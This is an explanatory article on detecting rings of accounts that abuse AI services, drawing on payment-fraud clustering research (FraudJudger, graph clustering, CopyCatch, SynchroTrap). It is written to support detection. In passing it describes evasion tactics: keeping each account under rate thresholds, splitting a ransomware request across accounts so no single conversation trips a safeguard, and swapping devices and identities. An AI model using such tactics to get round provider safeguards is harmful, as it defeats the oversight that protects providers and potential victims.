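# Finding coordinated abuse of AI services by clustering account behaviour: what carries over from payment-fraud detection

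## What is coordinated abuse of AI services, and why examine groups of accounts?

Coordinated abuse of an AI service means breaking the service's rules through several accounts that one person or group controls. Such a set of accounts is called a ring. The service may be a chat application such as ChatGPT or Claude, a coding assistant, or an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. Providers apply most of their rules to individual accounts. Each account has its own free allowance, rate limit and record of past violations, and can be banned separately. Someone with a thousand accounts therefore gets a thousand free allowances and rate limits, and their violations are spread across a thousand records.

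Payment platforms face the same problem with fraud rings, whose accounts look ordinary individually. Some platforms group users by behaviour and use a small number of confirmed fraud cases to decide which groups are suspect. An AI provider could try the same, since it too sees a lot of behaviour and can investigate only a little of it.

Not every AI service forbids holding several accounts. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) read the terms of 62 AI services for *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* and found that 35 restrict the use of multiple accounts or repeated claims on free allowances. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the use of Claude, forbids creating multiple accounts for certain purposes, such as avoiding detection or getting round the product's safeguards. It also forbids automated account creation and returning under a different account after a ban. So a detector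 has to establish both that accounts share an operator and that the operator uses them to break a rule.

### The main forms

The simplest form is the repeated free trial, in which a person uses up the free allowance and signs up again with a new email address. Doing this in bulk is called account farming, which means creating or buying many accounts to collect free allowances, evade limits or replace banned accounts. A free trial of ordinary software costs the seller almost nothing, but an AI company pays for computing on every request. In Every's *How Stripe is building for an agent native world*, Emily Sands, head of data and AI at the payments company Stripe, described a large AI company that spent $25 on model use per free trial and converted 4% of trials, so each paying customer cost it $625. She said the great majority of the people on those trials were abusers. *How AI changes the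 fight against fraud*, a talk from Stripe's April 2026 conference, describes a single user who opened more than 86,000 accounts at one AI company and never made a legitimate payment. In the same talk, Jacob Witt, a product manager at the coding tool Cursor, said that Cursor first required a credit card for its trials and later dropped the trials. Vo (2026), in *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder*, describes ending free trials at a one-person AI company after losing tens of thousands of dollars in a year.

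The second form is resold access, in which the operator sells access through the accounts, often using a relay service, a business or program that passes its own customers' requests to an AI provider through accounts it controls. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers to resell or lease access to an account, and Anthropic's policy names services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. Hou and colleagues found 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into an independent API, 93% of them dating from 2026. They traced 1,588 routes from these projects to a model, and on 304 of them the code chooses among several accounts or rotates through them, so that the requests draw on separate allowances. These are counts of published software, so they don't show how many people run it or how many accounts they use with it.

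Distillation is an ordinary technique in which a weaker model is trained to reproduce a stronger model's answers. It is illicit when the answers come from another company's model and are collected in breach of that company's terms. Distillation needs a great many answers, which is a reason to spread the collection over many accounts. Anthropic forbids training a model on Claude's outputs without permission and has published cases of mass extraction. An operator may pay in full for every request, in which case the warning signs a payment company looks for, such as a failed charge, never appear.

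Finally, an operator can split harmful work across accounts. Suppose someone wants to build ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. One account asks how a program lists the files on a network, another asks for fast encryption code, and a third asks for help writing a firm but polite demand for payment. Each request could be innocent, and only someone who sees all three conversations together has much reason to worry. An operator can also send the same forbidden request from many accounts, so that a ban removes only one of them. Anthropic's policy covers both patterns. They may involve far fewer requests than the other forms of abuse and cause no financial loss.

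### Why checks on single accounts fail

If a service gives each free account 100 requests a day, an operator could open 400 accounts and have a script make 90 requests a day from each. No account reaches its limit, so a rule that flags accounts over the limit finds nothing. Together the accounts make 36,000 requests a day, 360 times one person's free allowance. Hou and colleagues describe the general problem, in which every request can pass its own check while the combined use exceeds what the user is allowed.

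The provider could instead flag accounts at 80 requests a day, which would catch the ring but also every honest user who sent that many. Once the operator noticed, they could get the same 36,000 requests from 720 accounts sending 50 each. In general, an operator who wants R requests a day and keeps every account at or below t needs at least R/t accounts. A stricter threshold therefore only forces the operator to create more accounts, which takes little work. According to Stripe's guide for businesses, *How to detect fake users and multiaccount sign-up abuse*, a script that can generate hundreds of accounts takes a few hours to set up.

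*Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking havoc* (Roberts, 2026) reports Sands's observation that abusers use software agents to exhaust an allowance in minutes, before anyone at the company can investigate. The operator may therefore have finished with a single account before it has enough history to judge.

The 400 accounts are much easier to notice when examined together. One account making 90 requests a day is unremarkable, but chance is an unlikely explanation for 400 accounts that started in the same week and all make 90 requests a day at even intervals.

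### How common it is

The most widely quoted figures come from Stripe, which handles payments for many AI companies and sells them Radar, a fraud-detection product that now screens sign-ups. According to Plushcap's *March 2026 Summaries* (2026), a digest of company blogs, Stripe reported that month that 7.4% of sign-ups at AI companies involved multi-account abuse, based on data from November 2025 to February 2026. Sands gave the same figure, rounded to 7%, in the interview with Every. In May, Bakouch wrote in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* that more than one sign-up in six at such companies was "linked to multi-account abuse". One in six is 16.7%, so at face value the share more than doubled within months.

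The two figures probably do not measure the same thing. Endigest's *Analyzing first party fraud trends*, an automatic summary of the original post, says the March figure covered sign-ups "implicated in suspected multiaccount abuse". The May post's "linked to" is looser and could include a sign-up that only shares a device with a known abuser. Stripe's other statements from the same spring differ again. Bakouch said at the April conference that Stripe suspected 14% of new accounts. Subscription Insider's *Stripe’s AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout* reports an April announcement by Stripe that a "bad actor" makes one in six attempted sign-ups, which would include abuse of any kind and attempts that never became accounts. A Stripe product page, *Stop abuse across the customer lifecycle*, attributes one in six registrations to bad actors "already known to Stripe".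 The May post does not say what period its figure covers or what makes a sign-up count as linked. *AI companies must watch out for freeloaders burning tokens for free* (Singh, 2026), an opinion piece by a Stripe regional head, still repeated the May figure in September.

Some of the rise is probably real. Lin and Wang, in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, report that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times more abusive free trials from November to February. But an improving model detects more abuse even when the amount of abuse hasn't changed. Free trial abuse is also a different category from multi-account abuse, though the two overlap.

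All of these figures also count suspected abuse, not confirmed abuse. Stripe's developer documentation for its detector, *Multi-account and account sharing abuse evaluation (v2)*, describes a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that the same customer is registering repeatedly, with 75 and above as the highest band. If the published shares come from scores like these, they depend on the threshold Stripe chose. Stripe also has a commercial interest. When the interviewer at Every asked how an AI company should protect itself, Sands began, "I would just adopt our highest-tier Radar plan." The experiences of Vo and of Cursor, itself a Radar customer, are good evidence that the abuse is real and expensive, but they don't give an overall share. The figures are most safely read as showing that Stripe's models flag somewhere between 7% and 17% of sign-ups at its AI customers as suspicious. It is unknown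 how many of those an investigation would confirm.

### The concepts behind detection

A behavioural feature is a number that describes what an account does, such as its requests per hour, the share of its requests that are about code, or the minutes between sign-up and first use. A few dozen of these numbers roughly describe an account. An embedding is a short list of numbers, learned by a model, that places similar accounts or texts close together. The numbers work like map coordinates, except that there are more than two and no person decides what each one stands for.

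Once accounts have positions, an algorithm can sort them into clusters, which are groups of accounts that are similar or linked. A link is usually a shared identifier, such as a payment card, device or address that appears on more than one account. Clustering alone does not show that accounts are abusive. Four hundred accounts with the same daily pattern of activity could be an abuse ring or the first-year students on a programming course.

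To tell the difference, a provider needs confirmed labels, which are verdicts, reached by investigation or a reliable outside event, that an account is abusive or legitimate. These labels are scarce because investigations take time, while records of ordinary activity accumulate automatically. Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. If investigators confirm labels for five accounts in the invented ring, and clustering has grouped all 400 together, those five labels are also evidence about the other 395.

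Four measures help in judging a detector. Suppose the invented service has 100,000 accounts and the ring's 400 are the only abusive ones. The base rate, the share of all accounts that are abusive, is 0.4%. A detector flags 1,000 accounts, of which 300 belong to the ring. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, is 30%. Its recall, the share of abusive accounts that it flags, is 300 out of 400, or 75%. Its false positive rate, the share of legitimate accounts that it flags, is 700 out of 99,600, or about 0.7%.

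Even with a false positive rate of only 0.7%, seven in ten of the flagged accounts are innocent, because the base rate of abuse is so low that legitimate accounts outnumber abusive ones by 249 to 1. The table holds recall and the false positive rate fixed and changes only the base rate, using Stripe's two figures as if they were true rates of abuse.

| Abusive accounts in 100,000 | Abusive accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Precision |
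|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (0.4%) | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| 7,400 (7.4%) | 5,550 | 651 | 90% |
| 16,667 (one in six) | 12,500 | 586 | 96% |

A detector that does well on new sign-ups, where abuse is common, may therefore do badly on long-standing customers, where it is presumably rare. Vendors' claims also need careful reading. Lin and Wang say that Radar predicts abusive trials with 90% accuracy, and the April talk gives 95% precision. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, so at a base rate of 7.4%, a detector that never flags anyone is 92.6% accurate. Both figures are given without recall, so a buyer can't tell from them how much abuse gets through.

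### The idea to be tested

The method assumes that accounts run by one operator behave more alike than unrelated accounts do. This is reasonable because nobody runs 400 accounts by hand, so the accounts tend to share a script, a timetable and a purpose. Stripe's guide describes accounts that appear in short bursts or at regular intervals, and accounts that go straight to the most valuable action and then become inactive, whereas real users explore. This is a vendor's advice, given without measurements.

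Shared identifiers would be simpler evidence, but an operator can replace them. The guide lists disposable email addresses, tools that fake a browser's technical fingerprint, and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Bakouch told the April conference that generative AI had also removed older giveaways such as gibberish email addresses and inconsistent names. An operator can get a new address for almost nothing, but changing what the accounts do may defeat some of the purpose of opening them.

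Behaviour is not always a reliable sign of coordination. Accounts in one ring may behave differently from one another, as when a relay service uses them to send requests from many strangers. Unrelated accounts may also behave alike. Cursor previously did not charge for requests that ended in an error, and it counted cancelled requests as errors. Witt described how users let the agent write its code, cancelled at the last moment and kept the code without paying, and how instructions for doing this later appeared in public code repositories. People who independently follow the same published instructions can look like one operator.

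It is also not enough for a ring's accounts to be more alike on average. Suppose that, in the embedding, the 399 other accounts in the invented ring all lie within a certain distance of a given member. If 1% of the 99,600 accounts outside the ring do too, that adds 996 accounts, and the ring makes up only 29% of the neighbourhood. If 0.1% do, that adds about 100, and the ring's share rises to 80%. For a ring of 20 accounts, the same 0.1% puts about 100 outside accounts alongside the 19 other members, so the ring's share is 16%.

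## How can a payment platform find new fraud rings with few confirmed cases?

Deng and Ruan (2019) describe FraudJudger, a semi-supervised system for finding fraudsters with few confirmed labels, and test it on data from Bestpay, a Chinese payment platform.

### Why confirmed labels are few, late and biased

Platforms get many of their fraud labels from chargebacks, in which a cardholder disputes an unfamiliar charge and the bank that issued the card takes the money back from the business that received it. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) describes chargebacks as one of the most common fraud labels in online commerce. The platform doesn't have to investigate, because the cardholder notices the problem and the bank decides the case.

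The label comes late, however. According to Stripe's *How disputes work*, cardholders typically have 120 days to open a dispute, and the process can then take two or three months. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay at the payment company Ant International for payments made in April and May 2026. Of the chargebacks that had arrived by late October, 64% came within 30 days of the payment, 85% within 60 days and 94% within 90. Banks can block a suspicious card sooner. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that one working system blocked 30% of compromised cards within a day of the first fraud, and most within a week to ten days. Even this is slow if a ring uses its accounts for a few days and then abandons them.

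Chargebacks also contain errors. Stripe's *An introduction to payment disputes* explains that some cardholders accidentally or deliberately dispute charges they really made. Visa's *Dispute Management Guidelines for Visa Merchants* (2024) lists a confusing merchant name among the common causes of mistaken fraud claims. Some fraud is also never labelled as fraud. According to Stripe's *Issuing disputes*, Visa and Mastercard count a payment as fraudulent only if the cardholder denies taking part in it, so someone whom a scammer talked into paying has to dispute the charge on other grounds. And if a person opens 500 accounts to collect 500 sign-up bonuses, there may be no cardholder with a charge to dispute.

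The platform's investigators can fill some of these gaps, but they have time to check only a few of the detection system's alerts. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that for the rest, the platform has to wait for customers to complain, and some customers rarely read their statements. The missing labels can badly distort a test of a detector. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, He and Loh (2026) tested a detector on a case of credit card fraud at Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company. According to the available police labels, only 17% of the flagged users were fraudsters, but after checking flagged users without a label by hand, He and Loh estimated that at least 87% were.

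Investigators mostly look at accounts that an existing rule has flagged, so their labels describe schemes the platform can already detect, and a new scheme starts with no labels. Blocking payments reduces the labels further, because a blocked payment can't produce a chargeback. The detector's own decisions therefore determine which labels arrive, which *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calls endogenous censoring. A platform could correct for this by investigating a random sample of accounts, but if 0.4% of accounts are abusive, a sample of 1,000 would contain about four abusive ones. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) says that six months or more can pass between detecting a possible problem and confirming it.

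### From raw records to an embedding

FraudJudger starts with two sets of records for each user. The operation records have 20 fields and cover actions such as changing a password or viewing a balance, with the time, device and IP address. The transaction records have 27 fields, including the amount, the type of payment and the balance afterwards. The system joins the two sets by user ID. It one-hot encodes non-numerical fields, giving each possible value its own column, which holds a 1 if that value applies and a 0 if not. It also combines related fields into summary statistics, which it uses as new features.

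This gives 2,174 features per user. Deng and Ruan drop those with more than 30% of their values missing, which leaves 940. Some of the best evidence for linking accounts has gaps that large. The MAC address, which identifies a device's network hardware, is missing from 89.9% of the operation data, and the device is missing from 34.2% of the transaction data. IP addresses have fewer gaps, but the remaining features mostly describe behaviour.

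A model trained on few labels can easily learn chance patterns among 940 features instead of signs of fraud, so FraudJudger compresses the features with an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns a user's features, x, into a much shorter list of numbers, z, called the user's embedding. The decoder then uses z to produce x′, a reconstruction of x. Training needs no labels because the correct output is the input itself. In the main test, z has 100 numbers, which is too few to store every detail of the 940 features, so the encoder can do well only by capturing patterns that many users share.

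A plain autoencoder can place its embeddings almost anywhere, with large empty gaps between them, as long as the decoder can still reconstruct the input. The distance between two users' embeddings may then be a poor measure of how similar the users are. An adversarial autoencoder reduces this problem by adding a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the embeddings from random draws from a chosen distribution, here a Gaussian (bell curve). Training also adjusts the encoder to make its embeddings harder to distinguish from those draws, so they gradually take on the shape of the Gaussian. The technique comes from generative adversarial networks, which are trained in the same way to produce realistic artificial data.

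FraudJudger's encoder has a second output, y, which predicts whether the user is a fraudster. The decoder receives both y and the embedding z. FraudJudger also has two discriminators, D₁ for the embeddings and D₂ for the predictions. D₂ compares the encoder's predictions with random labels drawn in the real-world proportion of fraudsters to legitimate users.

Training minimises four losses (measures of error). In the formulas, E is an average over users, and D₁(z) and D₂(y) can be read as the estimated probabilities that z and y, respectively, came from the encoder rather than a random draw.

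- The reconstruction loss, E[(x − x′)²], is small when the decoder's output is close to the original record.
- The discriminator loss for D₁ is −E[a log D₁(z) + (1 − a) log(1 − D₁(z))], where a is 1 for an embedding from the encoder and 0 for a random draw. It is small when D₁ tells them apart. The loss for D₂ has the same form.
- The generator loss, −E[log(1 − D₁(z)) + log(1 − D₂(y))], is small when the discriminators take the encoder's outputs for random draws.
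- The classifier loss, −E[b log y + (1 − b) log(1 − y)], compares the verdict with the confirmed label b, which is 1 for a fraudster. If the encoder gives a confirmed fraudster a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.3.

A second version of *FraudJudger*, which Deng, Ruan and colleagues wrote with co-authors from Bestpay, explains how the model trains on labelled and unlabelled users. A labelled user contributes to all four losses, and an unlabelled user to all except the classifier loss. The unlabelled majority therefore shapes the embedding, while the encoder learns from the labels which kinds of behaviour are fraudulent.

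D₂ requires the base rate before any detection has taken place. Deng and Ruan could calculate it because every user in the Bestpay data had a label. A platform with few labels would have to guess, and if it assumed 14% when the true rate was 0.4%, training would push the encoder towards flagging far too many users.

### From an embedding to suspect clusters

The classifier finds users who resemble known fraudsters. To look for other fraudsters, Deng and Ruan train another adversarial autoencoder without the verdict y, D₂ or the classifier loss. Its embedding depends only on behaviour, so the existing labels can't influence which users are close together.

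The system then groups these embeddings with k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts them into a number of clusters, k, chosen in advance. It starts with k centre points and assigns each account to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its accounts, and repeats the two steps until the assignments stop changing. This makes the total squared distance between accounts and their centres small, though not always as small as possible. Every account ends up in some cluster, even an account that resembles no other.

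Finally, FraudJudger calculates what share of each cluster the classifier has flagged. If the share is above a threshold, which Deng and Ruan set at 70% in their test, the system treats the whole cluster as fraudulent, and the members that the classifier had passed as legitimate become suspects. For example, if 150 users in a cluster of 200 are flagged, the share is 75%, so the other 50 become suspects. The platform can add the suspects to its blacklist and derive new detection rules from them.

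### The test on Bestpay's data

The data covers 30 days and more than 29,000 users, of whom 4,046 (13.78%) were manually labelled as fraudsters. Deng and Ruan used 20,000 users for training and the other 9,354 for testing, and gave FraudJudger only a fraction of the training labels. For comparison, they trained three established supervised methods, which learn only from labelled users: linear discriminant analysis, which separates fraudsters from other users with a weighted sum of the features, and random forest and AdaBoost, which combine the votes of many simple classifiers.

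They measured success mainly by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. A classifier gives each user a score, and the platform flags users who score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the recall and the false positive rate, and the ROC curve plots one against the other for every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen fraudster scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate user, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

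| Method | Share of training labels used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FraudJudger | 5% | 0.944 |
| FraudJudger | 10% | 0.983 |
| FraudJudger | 20% | 0.985 |
| AdaBoost | all | 0.975 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | all | 0.946 |
| Random forest | all | 0.930 |

With a tenth of the labels, FraudJudger achieved an AUC just 0.008 higher than AdaBoost, the best supervised method. This supports the idea that unlabelled behaviour can replace a good deal of labelling, but Deng and Ruan report no repeated runs to show how much the figures vary by chance. The paper's second version also gives the same six AUC values to three decimal places, but for a test set of 6,000 users and networks with different layer sizes, so one of the two descriptions is probably inaccurate.

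"Ten per cent of the labels" still means 2,000 labelled users, about 276 of them fraudsters. If 0.4% of users are fraudsters, a platform that labelled users at random would need to check about 69,000 people to find that many.

AUC is also a weak measure here because it covers thresholds no platform would use. One variant of Han and colleagues' payment model had a higher AUC than the full version (0.934 against 0.916), but it caught less of the fraud when each could act on only 0.5% of payments (17% against 28%). Deng and Ruan also chart precision and recall, but not how much fraud their system would catch with a small number of interventions.

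The second version adds a test on Wikipedia vandals. With labels for 700 of 7,000 training users, FraudJudger reached a precision of 95% and a recall of 93%. With 175 labels, it reached 97.5% and 86.5%. This is better evidence that the classifier can work with few labels. However, half of the test users were vandals. The results with 700 labels imply a false positive rate of about 5%, so precision would fall to about 7% at a base rate of 0.4%.

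### How well the clusters gathered the fraudsters

For the clustering stage, Deng and Ruan introduce cluster recall, the share of all fraudsters who are in clusters that count as fraudulent. They compare their embedding with the raw features and with two other kinds of autoencoder, using the 70% threshold throughout.

| Input to k-means | 10 clusters | 50 clusters | 100 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
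| Raw features | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| FraudJudger | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

Compressing the features helps, since every autoencoder beats the raw data at every number of clusters. The case for the adversarial kind is weaker, because its lead over the denoising autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct records from damaged copies, shrinks from 0.16 with 10 clusters to 0.04 with 100. Cluster recall was zero when the embedding had only one or two numbers, and the best results came at around 128.

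The scores rise from left to right partly just because there are more clusters. If every user had a cluster of their own, every fraudster would be in a cluster that was 100% fraudulent, and cluster recall would be 1. Results can therefore be compared fairly only when the number of clusters is the same. Even with 100 clusters, 41% of the fraudsters were in clusters that the rule would treat as legitimate.

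Cluster recall also doesn't measure how well the clustering stage does its job, which is to find fraudsters the classifier missed. The other autoencoders in the comparison have no classifier, so Deng and Ruan presumably used the true labels to decide which clusters were fraudulent. In use, the system would have only the classifier's predictions. Deng and Ruan do not report how many of the missed fraudsters the clusters recovered, or how many legitimate users became suspects along with them.

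The second number could be large. Suppose the 150 flagged users in the cluster of 200 are all fraudsters, and the classifier caught 90% of the fraudsters there. It then missed about 17, so about 33 of the 50 suspects are innocent.

### Does FraudJudger find new patterns?

Deng and Ruan say that their system, FraudJudger, can discover fraudsters whom existing rules can't detect. The 70% rule supports this claim only for close variants of known schemes. Suppose a ring changes its known scheme a little, and the classifier flags 320 of its 400 accounts. If the 400 accounts form a cluster, 80% of it is flagged, so the rule also catches the 80 accounts that the classifier missed. Now suppose a ring invents a scheme unlike anything in the labels, and the classifier flags 5 of its 400 accounts. Even if all 400 form a tighter cluster than the first ring's accounts, only 1.25% of it is flagged, so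 FraudJudger treats the cluster as legitimate.

The same would happen if investigators had confirmed those five accounts as abusive and checked no others in the cluster, because the rule measures the flagged share of the whole cluster.

A convincing test would remove one type of fraud from the training labels and count how much of it the clusters recovered. This wasn't possible with the Bestpay data because, as Deng and colleagues disclose in the second version, all the fraud in it was of one type, "illegal bonus-getting", in which users collected bonuses they weren't entitled to. The second version also leaves out the label-free autoencoder, the 70% rule and cluster recall, and presents FraudJudger simply as a classifier that needs few labels. Deng and colleagues don't explain these changes.

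It does keep a picture in which k-means divides the users into five groups, with most of the fraudsters in one. Deng and colleagues argue that this shows a natural separation, because the clustering uses no labels. But the embedding in the picture comes from a model trained with 10% of the labels, so the labels had helped to separate the fraudsters before k-means ran.

The test also doesn't show that FraudJudger finds rings, because the labels record whether a user committed fraud, not who controlled the account. The method groups users by behaviour, so two strangers who collect bonuses in the same way belong in the same cluster. Small rings are also easy to miss in large clusters. If k-means divides 29,000 users into 100 clusters, the average cluster has 290 members, and a ring of 20 would make up 7% of it. Even if the classifier flagged all 20, the cluster could contain at most eight other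 users and still pass the 70% threshold. Bestpay has more than 200 million users, so keeping the average cluster at 290 would take almost 700,000 clusters.

The test conditions were favourable in other ways too. Fraudsters made up 13.78% of the sample, and the training and test users came from the same 30 days, whereas a detector in real use has to recognise fraud that happens after its training period. Deng and Ruan argue that the system would still work if fraudsters changed part of their behaviour, but they report no test on a later period or against people trying to evade it.

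### What has changed in later work

The main advance is that detectors need fewer labels because they learn from far more unlabelled data. Han and colleagues trained a network of 93 million parameters on 24.5 million unlabelled payment histories. They split each history in two, and the network had to pick the later part that matched the earlier one from a set that included later parts of other histories. Random alternatives make this task too easy, because someone who makes 300 payments a month is unlikely to drop to three. So they used only alternatives with a similar number, size and timing of payments. This restriction raised the share of fraud that the detector caught from 5.6% to 24.6%, when it could act on 0.5% of payments and had a tenth of the training labels. The same problem could affect account clustering, because an embedding may mainly sort accounts by how active they are.

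On Ant's digital wallet business, the pretrained network caught 28% of the fraud in a later period after training on 76 confirmed fraud cases. The same network without pretraining caught 10% after training on all 732 cases. The figure of 76 somewhat understates how many confirmed cases were used, because Han and colleagues used another 807 to choose the training settings and the best version of the model. On a shopping platform, pretraining made the results worse when the network had the fewest labels.

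Unlike Deng and Ruan, Ant also tested its system on live payments, randomly dividing about 28 million of them among three detectors from June to October 2026. The chargeback rate with the new system was 37.7% lower than with the previous one. For the first eight weeks at one business, the detectors scored payments without blocking any, so even fraud with a high score could lead to a chargeback. The new system identified 30% of this fraud and the previous one 7%. This is strong evidence that learning from unlabelled behaviour works for payment fraud. However, the system scores individual payments, and its final training stage still depends on labelled cases of known fraud.

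The network grouped some suspicious behaviour without labels. Users in one region of its embedding typically retried a rejected payment after 4.8 minutes, compared with 22.8 hours elsewhere, and often used a different card or device. However, Han and colleagues selected this region after looking at the results, and their category for it includes legitimate users who behave similarly.

There is much less evidence on schemes that nobody has labelled. *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) examines detectors for this task. Each detector learns from 50 examples of one kind of anomaly and some normal cases, then has to find other kinds as well. Three of the eight test datasets have real fraud labels, but each has only one class of fraud, so they contain no unseen kind to find. The other five use stand-ins, such as research papers from rare subject areas relabelled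 as anomalies.

These stand-ins can be wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested pseudo-labelling, in which a model's own confident guesses are added to its training labels. It raised AUC by 0.038 to 0.065 on three of the artificial datasets but did not help on any of the real fraud datasets. The proposal in FraudJudger to blacklist suspects and derive new rules from them relies on a similar idea. Hossain and colleagues also found that researchers commonly report a model's score from the point in training where it does best on the test data, a point nobody could identify in practice. This inflated AUC by 0.045 to 0.080 on the same three artificial datasets.

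Other detectors don't use labels. *CAMERA* (2026) learns what normal accounts look like and flags any account in a sparsely populated region, assuming that fraudsters are rare. That assumption fits most platforms better than it fits the Bestpay sample. But hundreds of near-identical accounts could form a dense region of their own, so they would no longer look like outliers. He and Loh's detector uses links instead, looking for merchants where suspicious accounts gather.

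A platform can also look for small, dense clusters and have people judge them, regardless of the classifier's output. Cordeiro, Lee and Faloutsos (2025), in *FRAUDGUESS*, did this with millions of card transactions from an unnamed financial institution. For each card, they counted the transactions, the distinct amounts and the distinct intervals between transactions, and calculated the median amount. They plotted these measures against each other and marked unusual groups by hand. One card had made 66 payments in a day, mostly of $0.99 and about three minutes apart. The institution had considered these payments honest, but confirmed them as fraud after a review.

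The search found three kinds of behaviour that the institution's experts hadn't known about. The experts judged one to be fraud and another highly suspicious. In the third, cards made bursts of payments about a second apart. The experts agreed that this was very unusual but could not tell whether it was fraud.

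## What other ways are there to group accounts?

FraudJudger groups users who behave alike, whether or not their accounts have the same owner. Other detectors use more direct evidence of who controls an account, such as the cards and devices it shares with other accounts or when it acts. Several of them can also flag a ring without needing any confirmed cases.

### Shared identifiers

Two accounts that pay with the same card probably have the same owner, but two that share an IP address may only have used the same café's wifi. A platform that links accounts only through cards and similarly reliable identifiers misses rings that avoid reusing them. If it also links accounts through every shared IP address, it finds more rings but groups many unrelated accounts.

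*Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (Liu, 2025) describes a system for an unnamed payment platform that treats hard and soft links between accounts differently. A hard link is a shared phone number, email address, credit card, bank account or national ID. A soft link is a shared device, browser cookie or IP address.

The system first merges each group of accounts connected by hard links into a "super-node". If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a phone number with C, all three go into the same super-node, even though A and C share nothing. It then adds up the soft links between each pair of super-nodes, so a pair sharing 50 devices gets a much stronger connection than a pair sharing two.

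An algorithm called LINE then computes an embedding of 128 numbers for each super-node in this network. Half of the numbers are similar for super-nodes with a strong direct connection, and the other half are similar for super-nodes with the same neighbours, which can reveal two parts of a ring that never shared a device. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that can leave points unclustered, then finds the dense groups. Analysts prioritise these groups for review by size, density and signs of fraud such as chargebacks.

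In 90 days of data, merging reduced 25 million accounts to 7.7 million super-nodes. Clustering time can grow with the square of the number of points, so the smaller network can take about a tenth of the time. Liu reports that the system covered about twice as many of the known fraudulent accounts as hard links alone, and that precision remained high. But the paper doesn't give the actual coverage or precision, so coverage could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%.

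The data also shows that a link is not proof of abuse. According to Liu, 68% of the super-nodes contain only one account. That is about 5.2 million accounts, so the other 19.8 million, or 79%, share a hard identifier with at least one other account. Most of those can hardly be fraudulent, since some people have two accounts and some families share a phone number.

The method depends on a ring reusing something across its accounts. An operator who gives every account its own device and invented identity leaves no links, and Liu acknowledges that clustering cannot find such accounts. An operator who changes devices often can split a ring into groups too small to count as clusters. One who works from an internet café can be hard to tell apart from the café's other customers.

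### Actions at the same time

Accounts run by one operator often do the same things at about the same time. Facebook built two detectors that use this pattern to find abuse such as fake Likes, which operators sell to the owners of Facebook Pages. Accounts are hard to obtain, so an operator tends to use the same ones for many customers.

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) calls the resulting pattern lockstep behaviour. A group is suspicious if at least n users all Liked the same m or more Pages and the group's Likes for each Page fell within a set period. Facebook keeps its real limits secret, but the paper uses 20 users, five Pages and one week as an example. Each Page has its own week, so an operator can't avoid detection by waiting months between customers. The system also allows for users who skipped some of the Pages.

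Checking every combination of users and Pages would take far too long, so CopyCatch starts from a random Like and collects other users who Liked that Page at about the same time. It looks for other Pages that these users have in common, drops users who don't fit, and repeats the process until the group stops changing. It does this from many starting points at once. Beutel and colleagues chose not to start from known offenders because they thought this would build in assumptions about attackers and make it easier for them to hide.

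Facebook's staff investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters from February 2013 and found that all 22 involved fraudulent Likes. With a sample this small, the true share could be as low as about 87%. Only five of the clusters came from fake accounts. In the others, the operator had taken control of real people's accounts, mostly through malicious browser extensions. Synchronised actions can therefore reveal a common operator even when the accounts belong to different real people.

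The rule also restricts an operator who knows it. Suppose someone with 1,000 accounts wants to add Likes to 100 Pages at once. Without the rule, they could add 100,000. Under the example limits, if they take the Pages one by one and add as many Likes as possible to each, all 1,000 accounts can Like the first four Pages, but only 19 can Like each of the other 96, for a total of 5,824. Finding the best strategy is related to a problem in graph theory that was unsolved when the paper appeared.

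CopyCatch relies on a user being able to Like a Page only once, but logins, uploads and requests to an AI model can be repeated. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes a second Facebook system, SynchroTrap, that handles repeated actions. It records who acted, when, and a "constraint object", something the operator can't easily vary. This may be the IP address the action came from or the action's target, such as the Instagram account that a user followed. Two actions by different users match if they have the same constraint object and happen within a set time of each other.

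The similarity of two accounts is their number of matching actions divided by the number of distinct actions, with each match counted once:

similarity = matches ÷ (actions by A + actions by B − matches)

Suppose the constraint object is the IP address and the time limit is one hour. Account A uploads photos at 9:00, 11:00, 14:00, 16:00 and 20:00. Account B uploads from the same address at 9:20, 11:45, 14:10 and 18:00. B's first three uploads match A's, but the last is two hours from A's nearest upload. The similarity is 3 ÷ (5 + 4 − 3) = 0.5. If B's 14:10 upload had come from a different address, only two uploads would match, and the similarity would be 2 ÷ (5 + 4 − 2), or about 0.29.

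Neither the time nor the IP address would be enough on its own to group accounts. An account that makes 90 evenly spaced requests a day makes one every 16 minutes, so if requests within an hour of each other count as matching, any two such accounts would match. Cao and colleagues found that most IP addresses used to log in to Facebook served fewer than 100 people a day, but a few served more than 100,000.

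SynchroTrap links each pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold and puts two accounts in the same cluster if a chain of links connects them. A single account that resembles members of two groups can therefore merge the groups. To avoid punishing innocent users, Facebook acted only on clusters of more than 200 accounts, because its security team had found that almost all users in clusters of that size were malicious.

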